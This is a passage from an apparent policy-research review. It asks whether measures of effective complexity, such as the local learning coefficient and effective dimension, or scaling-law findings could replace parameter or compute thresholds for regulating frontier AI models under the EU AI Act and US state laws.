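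Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings that are near the trained weights and have a loss within a small tolerance ε of theirs. As ε shrinks, V(ε) behaves like a constant times ε^ℓ, in some cases with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent ℓ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose the loss is w₁² + w₂², a round bowl. The settings within the tolerance form a disc of area πε, so ℓ is 1. For a bowl in d dimensions, the coefficient ℓ is d/2, half the parameter count. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, ℓ is only 1/4, because far more of the surrounding space has low loss. Each time the tolerance halves, specifying the weights takes ℓ more bits.

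In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated exact learning coefficients for a tiny network that represents up to six features in two dimensions. Moving from a solution with five features to one with six fixes three more parameters and raises the coefficient by half that number, from 7 to 8.5.

Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by randomly perturbing the trained weights, with a preference for low loss, and measuring the average rise in loss. They then multiply that rise by n/log n. The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where the true value is known from theory. The true value is unknown for most other networks, and Lau and colleagues find the estimates useful mainly for comparing models that differ in only one respect, such as the learning rate.

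The estimator also requires a choice of scale, which the definition avoids. A setting γ controls how close the perturbed weights stay to the trained ones. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvatures λᵢ, the expected estimate is half the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ log n/n), which is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters for a particular α. In the four-parameter example, the true coefficient is 2, which counts the weakest direction in full, but the estimate can be well below 2 if γ is large.

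### Older measures and a similar name

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that a class of functions can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for four, so their VC dimension is 3. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels, on average. As Rahmouni (2026) stresses in *Information criteria as statistical complexity measures for AI models*, both measures describe the class and not the fitted model. An architecture's VC dimension is the same before and after training, whether the training data are recipes or virology papers, so it is a poor basis for a rule meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

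Description length can apply to a single trained model. Urdshals and colleagues extend the theory to neural networks and prove that, under certain conditions, the model's description length grows as ℓ × log n. This growth equals the classical (d/2) × log n when the loss is bowl-shaped, and it is slower when the model is redundant.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd gave "effective complexity" a different meaning. They defined it as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental. A long string of coin tosses has almost no effective complexity because it has almost no regularities. This definition applies to any object and has no particular connection to a network's weights. If a statute used the phrase without a formula, a court would have to choose between the two meanings.

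### Generalisation and capability

The theorems about these measures mostly concern generalisation, meaning how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to new data. They typically bound the error on new data by the error on the training data plus a penalty that grows with complexity. Abbas and colleagues prove a result of this type for the local effective dimension, bounding the probability that the two errors differ by more than a set amount for any weights in the ball around θ*. The bound grows as κ^(d_local/2), so the guarantee is stronger when the local effective dimension is lower. In singular learning theory, the leading term of the generalisation error for Bayesian learning is ℓ/n.

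These guarantees depend on conditions that large networks may not meet. The theorem of Abbas and colleagues assumes that the Fisher matrix has full rank, so that no direction is idle, but idle directions are the reason for wanting an effective dimension. Datres and colleagues object that such conditions exclude over-parametrised models. An earlier paper, *The power of quantum neural networks* (2020), introduced a similar bound and extended it to matrices without full rank. Abbas and colleagues say that the same idea would relax their own assumption. Datres and colleagues drop the full-rank condition, but can guarantee an informative bound only when there is plenty of data relative to the number of parameters.

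Even a perfect theorem of this type would not measure how capable or dangerous a model is, which is what legislators care about. A model that answers every multiple-choice question at random has no generalisation gap, because it does equally badly on training questions and new ones. A model that translates menus and a model that designs toxins could both have a tiny gap. The theorems also assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, but someone misusing a model may ask for things the training data hardly cover.

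A law that imposed duties above a threshold of effective complexity might even cover a network that had memorised noise and miss a more capable one that had learned a general rule. Urdshals and colleagues explain that a network can reach the same loss by memorising its training data, which takes up a large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution that needs few. The general solution is more useful but has lower complexity. Consistent with this, Abbas and colleagues found that the local effective dimension rose as they replaced more of the training labels with random ones.

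In other settings, complexity rises with learning. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient of Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that it increased during training. But solutions with equal complexity can perform differently, even in the six-feature network that Chen and colleagues studied. Two of its solutions have a coefficient of 8.5 but losses of 0.062 and 0.048.

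Rahmouni argues against any universal complexity score and recommends reporting a model's fit, complexity penalty and remaining uncertainty separately. This is sensible for a statistician comparing models, but it would not give a legislator a single threshold.

### What a statute would have to specify

A training compute threshold needs a number and a rule for what to count. A threshold based on effective complexity would need much more, including a reference dataset, because Fisher information, the Hessian and the local learning coefficient all depend on the data. A weight that affects only answers about viruses appears to have no effect if the data contain only recipes, so the regulator would need data that covered every ability of concern. Assembling such data is close to designing a capability test, but the resulting measurement would not show whether the model has those abilities.

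The statute would also have to fix the scale (α, n, ε or γ), and there may be no natural place to set it. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) applied MacKay's sum to the outputs of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, counting directions in the final layer that affect the next-token probabilities. The eigenvalues from about the 2nd to the 80th largest fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. With that pattern, dividing the cutoff by ten puts about ten times as many eigenvalues above it, and there is no gap between important and unimportant directions where a drafter could set the cutoff.

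The effective number of parameters also depends on parametrisation, the way a model's weights encode its function. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten changes the curvatures but not the outputs. If a change of units raised the weakest curvature in the four-parameter example from 0.01 to 1, the effective number of parameters at α = 1 would rise from 2.4 to 2.9. MacKay avoids this problem by letting the regulariser set the units, and Maddox and colleagues avoid it by comparing only models with the same parametrisation. A regulator comparing Llama 3 with DeepSeek-V3 could use neither method. The exact local learning coefficient is much better in this respect because it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

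Timing is a more basic obstacle, because the local measures need trained weights and so come too late for duties that apply before training. The global effective dimension and 2sED need no training run, but they average over all possible weights, so they provide little information about the particular model that training will produce.

The full Fisher matrix for Llama 3 405B would also be impractical to store, with about 1.6 × 10^23 entries. Researchers use approximations that avoid storing the matrix, but the law would have to specify which one to use.

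### Padding and redundancy

The best argument for measuring effective complexity is that it could discount weights that do nothing. A developer can delete such weights without making the model less capable. A law that counted parameters would treat the pruned model as smaller, while a good measure of effective complexity would give both versions the same value. Such a measure might also help with mixture-of-experts models, where drafters must now choose between total and active parameters, because measuring how much the weights matter would be more principled than either count.

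The definitions differ in how well they do this. The table applies them to the four-parameter example, and again after adding four weights that do not affect the output.

| Measure | Four weights | With four idle weights added |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 4 | 8 |
| Effective number of parameters, α = 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Effective number of parameters, α = 0.01 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Effective dimension, n = 1,000 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
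| Effective dimension, n = 1,000,000 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Sum of eigenvalues divided by the largest | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Twice the local learning coefficient | 4 | 4 |

Most of the measures pass the test, but the effective dimension of Berezniuk and colleagues does not quite pass. Its formula rescales the Fisher matrix so that the eigenvalues add up to the total number of parameters, including idle ones, which inflates the nonzero eigenvalues. With a million idle weights and n = 1,000, the four working weights would count as more than 11. The effect shrinks as n grows, but a regulator would have to correct the formula before using it to deal with padding.

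The local learning coefficient is the strongest candidate for a measure of effective complexity. Neither idle weights nor a change of coordinates affects it, and it has a theoretical link to compression. Urdshals and colleagues argue that the number of bits per weight needed to store a model, at a given loss of accuracy, should grow in proportion to ℓ/d, and their Pythia experiments broadly support this. A regulator with access to a finished model could use an estimate of the coefficient as supporting evidence, for example when deciding whether to examine a model with few parameters more closely, but the method is still far from ready for that use. Urdshals and colleagues tested models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the size of Llama 3 405B, and they warn that the estimates are sensitive to the chosen settings and probably differ from the true values.

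## Do complexity measures predict how networks behave?

A complexity measure might predict which of several networks trained on the same task will do best on new data, show how far a single model has progressed in its training, or rank models from different developers by capability, which is what a legal threshold requires. Experiments give partial support for the first two uses. None of the studies reviewed tests the third.

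### Comparisons across thousands of networks

Early tests of complexity measures usually covered only a few networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, and computed about 40 measures for them. The main experiment used every combination of three settings for each of seven training choices, including depth, width and learning rate, giving 3^7 = 2,187 networks. Nearly all reached the same low loss on the training images, so they differed mainly in their generalisation gap, the difference between their error on new images and on the training images.

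A good measure should be higher for networks with a larger gap. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how the measure and the gap order each pair of networks. It is 1 if the two orderings always agree, −1 if they always disagree and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with the gap, all networks | When only depth varies |
|---|---|---|
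| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.909 |
| VC dimension (estimated from a bound) | −0.251 | −0.909 |
| Spectral bound, from the largest singular value of each layer | −0.537 | −0.908 |
| Fisher–Rao norm, from Fisher information | 0.078 | −0.553 |
| Path norm, from the weights along every route through the network | 0.373 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.824 |
| The true gap with a little random noise added | 0.714 | 0.717 |

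Parameter count did worse than guessing because larger networks tended to have smaller gaps. Sharpness, which is high when a small change to the weights raises the training error to 10 percent, did best of the measures in the table. Its score of 0.484 means it ordered about 74 percent of pairs correctly. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure could score 0.362 by capturing only a network's depth, which makes the result for sharpness less impressive.

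Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected that averages can hide complete failures (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They compared networks that differed in a single respect, such as having two layers or three, and trained each version ten times from different random starts. With 24 measures and two image datasets, this gave about 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure failed completely on at least one change, predicting the wrong direction every time. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but many failed for most changes of depth. The effect of width was also hard to predict, partly because width made little difference. Only 328 of 4,000 changes in width affected generalisation enough to stand out from random variation.

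A measure that is right most of the time may be enough for a scientist, but a regulator has more reason to worry about the worst case, because developers set the depth and width of their models and could choose a design for which the measure fails.

Small changes in the training method can also shift a complexity measure. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, used two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, to train ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing. With small training sets, the path norm was about 100,000 with one optimiser and about 0.1 with the other. Cutting the second optimiser's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised its path norm to 100,000 or more, while the test error barely changed.

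Another measure was steadier, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and colour photographs, even though the networks' error rates on these datasets were clearly different. Zhang and Louis used a measure of how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data, and it correctly ranked the three datasets by difficulty. However, this measure excludes the training method by design, so it could not reflect improvements in training.

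### Tests of effective dimension and 2sED

The local effective dimension and 2sED are newer than the two large comparisons, and their inventors tested them on far fewer networks. Abbas and colleagues tested the local effective dimension on simple networks with two hidden layers that classified handwritten digits and small colour photographs. In one experiment, they made the networks larger. In the other, they replaced between 20 and 100 percent of the labels with random ones, using networks with about 100,000 parameters for the digits and 10 million for the photographs. In both experiments, the local effective dimension rose and fell with the generalisation error on both datasets.

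Jiang and colleagues had already warned against both designs. Random labels change the data artificially, so the results may not carry over to ordinary training. If an experimenter varies only one setting, such as network size, that setting may affect both the complexity measure and the error, making them correlate even without a direct link between them.

Another problem with the experiment on size is that Abbas and colleagues plotted the effective dimension as a fraction of the parameter count, so the downward trend doesn't show that larger networks have a lower effective dimension in absolute terms. If a network grows from 100,000 parameters to a million while its effective dimension grows from 40,000 to 200,000, the fraction falls from 40 to 20 percent even though five times as many parameters are active.

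Datres and colleagues tested whether 2sED, computed before training, could predict how well a network would learn. In one test, they compared three small networks that classify types of forest cover. Two had 976 and 1,007 parameters. The third had 1,005, but all its information had to pass through a layer of only two units. As the researchers expected, this network had the lowest 2sED, although it had more parameters than the smallest network.

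The order of the other two networks depended on the scale ε. The 976-parameter network ranked higher at a coarse scale, and the 1,007-parameter network ranked higher at a fine scale. This matched the training results, in which the smaller network reached the lower loss with 10,000 examples and the larger one did with 100,000. In this test, 2sED was more informative than parameter count. But the test compared 2sED with training loss, not with performance on new data. Llama 3 405B also has about 400 million times as many parameters as these networks.

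The two sets of results also differ on whether a high value is a good sign. A high 2sED indicated that a network could fit its training data well, whereas a high local effective dimension was associated with poor generalisation. A legislator using such measures would first have to decide whether the extra duties should apply above the threshold or below it.

### Double descent

In classical statistics, test error falls as a model gains parameters and captures more of the real pattern, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. In double descent, the error falls again once the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back to about three decades before the 2019 paper that made it well known.

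Maddox and colleagues showed that the effective number of parameters could explain the second fall in test loss. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, at different widths to sort photographs into 100 classes. As width increased, the test loss fell, rose and fell again. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, the effective number of parameters followed the test loss closely, even though Maddox and colleagues computed it from the training data alone. In this range, wider networks had more parameters but a lower effective number, and generalised better.

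The likely reason is that a network barely large enough to fit its data must have very precise weights. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training more easily finds a solution in a flat region, where the exact weights matter less. Maddox and colleagues showed this flatness in a network with 2,181 parameters. A large change to the weights along the 500 flattest directions changed no point's label, but a change about 100 times smaller along the three steepest directions substantially moved the boundary between the classes.

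When depth and width were both varied in a second type of network, wide, shallow networks tended to overfit and had a high effective number of parameters, while deeper ones had a lower effective number and a lower test loss. Networks with the same parameter count had very different test losses, so the count could not distinguish them.

These results are the best evidence that effective complexity can improve on parameter count, but they would be hard to extend to frontier models. Maddox and colleagues used only 100 eigenvalues for ResNet-18. Each adds at most 1 to the sum, so the estimate could not exceed 100, however large the network. The relationship also held only when training loss was close to zero. A language model's pretraining loss stays well above zero because nobody can predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty.

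Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, studied double descent in decision trees, boosting and linear regression, but not in neural networks. They found that earlier experiments had added parameters in two different ways and plotted both on one axis. A decision tree can have at most one leaf for each training example, so the experimenters had added more parameters by averaging several full-grown trees. The second fall in error began exactly where the experimenters switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move the peak in error by switching earlier.

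The predictions of all these methods are weighted combinations of the training labels, and Curth and colleagues used the weights to calculate an effective number of parameters. When they plotted the double descent curves against this number, the curves returned to the traditional U shape. The researchers also found that a model that fits its training data exactly tends to use a different effective number of parameters on new inputs than on the training inputs. This is another reason a statute would have to name the reference data.

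Double descent may have little bearing on the models these laws cover. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. Common practices, such as stopping training early, may prevent it. The work on double descent is a good argument against equating parameter count with complexity, but it doesn't show how to compare two large language models.

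### Language models during training

The largest models in these studies are the Pythia models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient for copies of these models saved at different points in training. To measure how compressible each copy was, they rounded its weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5. They got similar results with other limits on the rise in loss.

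Over much of training, the number of bits needed to store each weight rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). However, Urdshals and colleagues left some of the saved copies of the model out of the fit. Both quantities also rise during training, so they could correlate strongly even if they had little to do with each other. But the theory had predicted a linear relationship, which makes coincidence less likely. The results are reasonable evidence that the estimate follows a real change within a model as it trains.

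Researchers also use the coefficient to study abrupt changes during training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only much later. This could help a developer track one model's training, but a regulator would need values comparable between models.

The true coefficient is unknown for language models, so the error of the estimates is also unknown. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark of networks whose exact coefficients can be calculated from theory. But for typical settings of the weights, this calculation is the main obstacle to using larger networks.

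A more basic doubt concerns the theory's assumption that the trained weights are at a local minimum, where any small change would raise the loss. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) considers this unlikely for language models and finds it surprising that the estimates work at all. It suggests that the estimates may describe the loss on only those patterns the model has already learned, for which the weights could be at a minimum. If so, estimates for two models that have learned different patterns would refer to different losses, so a regulator could not safely compare them.

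Compute may be a smaller obstacle. Urdshals and colleagues give no figure in their main text, but the formula for training compute gives a rough one, because each perturbation of the weights takes about as much arithmetic as a training step on the same text. If an estimate for Llama 3 405B required a billion tokens, it would take about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.01 percent of the compute used for training. The real figure could be much higher, especially if the analyst had to repeat the procedure to find suitable settings. The regulator would also need full access to the weights and enough hardware to run and modify the model.

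### Ranking models by capability

These experiments compare complexity measures with the generalisation gap, test loss, training loss or compressibility. None compares them with benchmark scores across different developers' models. Most of the networks classify images, and the Pythia models belong to a single family. The results therefore can't show whether a complexity measure would rank DeepSeek-V3 above or below Llama 3 405B, or whether the ranking would match their capabilities. Without that evidence, none of these measures can count as the "strong predictor" that the AI Act's preamble requires.

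A direct test would estimate the same measure on the same reference data for both dense and mixture-of-experts models from several developers. Researchers could then check whether the measure predicts benchmark scores, and whether it does so better than training compute.

The local learning coefficient needs to be compared with compute because both tend to rise during training, as do benchmark scores. Across copies of one model saved during training, the coefficient could therefore correlate well with benchmark scores without improving on predictions from compute alone. A better test would use models with similar compute but different capabilities, or pairs like DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 405B, for which compute is a poor guide to capability.

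## Training experiments that vary size, data and method

Researchers can test parameter count and training compute more directly than they can test the complexity measures, by training many language models that differ in one respect and comparing the results. Most of these experiments compare the models by their loss. They also tend to use small models, because every run costs money.

### Kaplan's scaling laws and Chinchilla

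A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, data or compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters cuts loss by about 5 percent if data and training time are plentiful. The network's shape mattered little, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. Parameter count therefore looked like a good summary of a model. The paper also advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a model should have 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. Over the next two years, developers built models with 175 billion, 280 billion and 530 billion parameters and trained each on roughly 300 billion tokens.

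Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can reduce one penalty only by increasing the other. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance is to increase parameters and data in about equal proportion. They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to the weights as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule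 of the same length for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it needed to.

To test their formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, using the same amount of compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
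| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| TriviaQA, factual questions answered from memory | 63.6% | 73.2% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. The comparison is imperfect, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and a slightly different mix of data, and these are the only two runs at that scale. But the gap is wide, and its direction matches the prediction from the 400 smaller runs.

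This is strong evidence against parameter count as a trigger. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered Gopher and exempted Chinchilla, the more capable model. A compute threshold would have treated the two alike, which is better but still imperfect. Megatron-Turing NLG, the model with 530 billion parameters, took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula, roughly 50% more than Chinchilla, but Chinchilla beat it on three of the four common-sense tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues give both scores. A high compute total may only mean that the developer used compute inefficiently.

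### Small models trained for longer

If every developer trained dense models by the Chinchilla recipe, parameter count and compute would select the same models, because a model's size would determine its training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues project that training should take 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a 280-billion-parameter model and 1.27 × 10^26 for a trillion-parameter model. The EU's threshold would then correspond to about 280 billion parameters, and the American states' threshold to a little under a trillion.

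Developers have since moved away from the recipe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter and stresses that this is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. The rule ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which is why Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for longer. The 8-billion-parameter version was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter, according to *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024). Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter.

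Parameter count is therefore an even worse guide now than in 2022, since the amount of training data may differ a hundredfold between two dense models of the same size. Compute reflects the extra data, but it tends to overrate small models trained on so much of it, because a larger model trained with the same compute would have had a lower loss. The EU's presumption is still unlikely to apply to these small models, because an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

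A developer can also shrink a model while training it. *The Journey Matters* (2025) examines training runs that start with a full set of weights and gradually delete most of them. The quality of the finished model depended on the average number of parameters over the run, not on the number left at the end. In the most extreme case without loss of quality, the finished model had half the parameters of an equally good dense model trained with the same compute, so an official who counted weights would rate the two models as different sizes.

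### Total and active parameters

There is more than one way to count the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. One measure is the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss, which Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) called the effective parameter count in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. This differs from MacKay's effective number of parameters, which requires no comparison with other models.

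Clark and colleagues trained 168 models, with up to 512 experts in a layer, and fitted a law in two variables, the parameters used per token and the number of experts. From this law they could calculate a model's effective parameter count, which is the size of the dense model that would perform equally well. For example, a model that uses 5 million parameters per token and has 128 experts has an effective count of about 55 million, far below its total parameter count.

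*The qs Inequality* (2026) applies a simpler version of the method to older results. A mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion active parameters reached a loss of 2.12, against 2.34 for a dense model with the same active size and training compute. Using the exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues, the dense model would have to be (2.34/2.12)^(1/0.076), or about 3.7, times as large to match the lower loss. For a smaller pair of models the factor is 5.3. These factors are sensitive to the exponent, and a value of 0.1 would reduce the 3.7 to 2.7.

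The early work also underestimated how well the design would scale. Clark and colleagues predicted that extra experts would stop helping once a model used between 83 billion and 937 billion parameters per token, depending on how it assigned tokens to experts. But they had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, and warned that the limit would rise with more data. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) also varied the amount of data, in more than 280 runs, and found that the savings grow with the compute budget. With 10^22 FLOP, their best dense model would have 18.8 billion parameters and train on 89 billion tokens, while their best model with 32 experts would use 12.2 billion parameters per token and train on 137 billion.

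Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found the same pattern at several fixed compute budgets. As models became sparser, with a smaller share of experts running for each token, the best total size rose, while the best active size and the loss fell. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reproduces this at five budgets. The compute saved depends on the model's design. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that at 10^22 FLOP, a model with 3.1 percent of its experts active can match a dense model trained with more than seven times the compute.

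If the sevenfold saving held at larger scales, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP would match a dense model trained at the EU's threshold. The nearly equal losses of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 405B give this long extrapolation some support, although differences in data and training may explain part of the gap in their compute. A single compute threshold for both designs is stricter on dense models.

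Ludziejewski and colleagues compared a dense model with mixture-of-experts models that had the same total parameters, 1.1 billion, and the same training compute. The mixture-of-experts models reached a lower loss because they used fewer parameters per token and so could train on more tokens within the budget. A threshold would not have identified the better models whether it was based on total parameters or compute, which were identical, or on active parameters, which were lower in the better models.

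Loss does not reliably predict reasoning performance either. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active. As they added experts, loss kept falling and scores on TriviaQA kept rising, but performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first and then got worse. Among models with the same loss, those that used more compute per token reasoned better. Reasoning performance peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, close to DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 22.

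Nakamura and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and also let the models use more compute to answer. Neither removed the gap between memory and reasoning. Abnar and colleagues likewise found that sparser models with the same loss did worse at reading comprehension, though step-by-step reasoning helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones of similar active size. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the exact optimum may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the results suggest that a drafter has no single correct way to count parameters, because total parameters track what a model can remember, while active parameters matter more for how well it reasons.

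The effective parameter count avoids that choice, but it would make a poor legal trigger. Each new design must be compared with its own set of dense models trained on the same data. The count is also derived from the loss, so a regulator with the data to calculate it could use the loss instead.

### Low-precision weights

Developers can store each weight with 16 bits, or round it to 8, 4 or even 1 to save memory and speed up the arithmetic. A rounded weight holds less information, so researchers have also fitted effective parameter counts for low precision. Kumar and colleagues trained 465 models at different precisions and proposed

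N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where P is the number of bits per weight and γ is a fitted constant. Each extra bit adds less than the one before. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, instead estimated a separate multiplier for each precision, relative to a 16-bit parameter. The second column of results also rounds the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer.

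| Precision during training | Weights only | Weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | not given | 0.857 |
| 4-bit | 0.923 | 0.747 |
| 2-bit | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| 1-bit | 0.466 | 0.067 |

By these figures, a model with 405 billion one-bit weights would perform like an ordinary model with about 189 billion parameters. The multipliers depend on the training technique. Frantar and colleagues read Kumar and colleagues' earlier results as showing a barrier at around 8 bits, whereas their own results favour 4 bits. *QuEST* (2025), which introduces a better low-precision training method, also finds the best trade-off at about 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses the approach.

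A law that counts operations also does not account for precision, since a 4-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one. At 4 bits or more, however, the correction for precision is at most about a quarter, which is small compared with the sevenfold saving from mixture-of-experts designs and the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a model's weights after training does more damage when the model was trained on more data, probably because each weight then holds more information. Beyond some point, further pretraining makes the rounded model worse, so a developer who released it would have used more compute to produce a weaker product.

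### How much a parameter can store

The best case for parameter count comes from experiments on memorization. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports on hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Some were trained on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. As the datasets grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Llama 3 405B could store about 180 gigabytes.

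The number of bits a network can memorise per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only about 0.8 bits per parameter for networks that memorise random labels, but the total a network can memorise again rises roughly linearly with parameter count.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used this relationship to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. Li's test has 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it must have stored them. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² of 0.91). For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count explained the scores better than the active count did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41),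 which agrees with the TriviaQA results of Nakamura and colleagues. Li also found no sign that newer models of a given size store more of these facts, although reasoning skills do seem to fit into ever smaller models.

The correlation is strong, but the test design inflates it. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which partly builds the expected ordering into the test. The resulting size estimates are also imprecise, with a 90 percent range of about a factor of three in either direction.

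Capacity is also only an upper limit on the facts a model stores. Chinchilla answered more TriviaQA questions correctly than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, because it was trained on nearly five times as much text. Parameter count might usefully supplement compute if the danger lay in a model's recall of obscure facts, but it would be of little use for a danger that depended on planning or writing code.

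### Distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training

The scaling laws describe pretraining on ordinary text. In a joint article, writers from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, and Google DeepMind argue that the laws fairly described how developers built models when the EU drafted the AI Act. Pretraining then took 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Since then, much of the improvement in models has come from methods that use comparatively little compute or use it outside the main training run.

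In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, while ordinary training text shows only the token that came next, so the student learns more from each example. An early case is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the compute. Meta also distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one. A student's own training compute understates its capability because much of that capability comes from the teacher's training. Whether a law includes the teacher's compute depends on its rules for counting compute.

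*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing a trained model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A tenfold saving is enough to take a model from the American threshold down to the European one. For model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it, the paper estimates a saving of 20 to 76 percent. It cautions that its estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings.

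Synthetic data is text written by another model. The student trains only on the finished text, not the teacher's probabilities, but it still benefits from the teacher's abilities. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text with GPT-4o for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining, and describes phi-4 as an extreme case. Developers also use models to filter data, add worked steps to mathematics problems and build practice tasks. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, developers used models to generate whole training environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

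Reasoning training has had the most dramatic effect. It uses reinforcement learning, often together with worked examples, to teach a model to solve problems in many steps. Two early cases stand out:

- OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, when set to think for longest. GPT-4o scored 48 percent. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.
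- DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. Those steps took about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the base model.

The o1 case is less certain because OpenAI has not published the compute figures or confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o. The model also spends more compute on each answer, so training was not the only cause of the gain. The DeepSeek case is clearer because it follows one model through training. R1-Zero's base model was DeepSeek-V3, and adding a fifth to V3's training compute brings the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, under half of the EU's threshold. Under the EU's measure, training compute, R1-Zero was only slightly larger than V3, but it was far better at mathematics.

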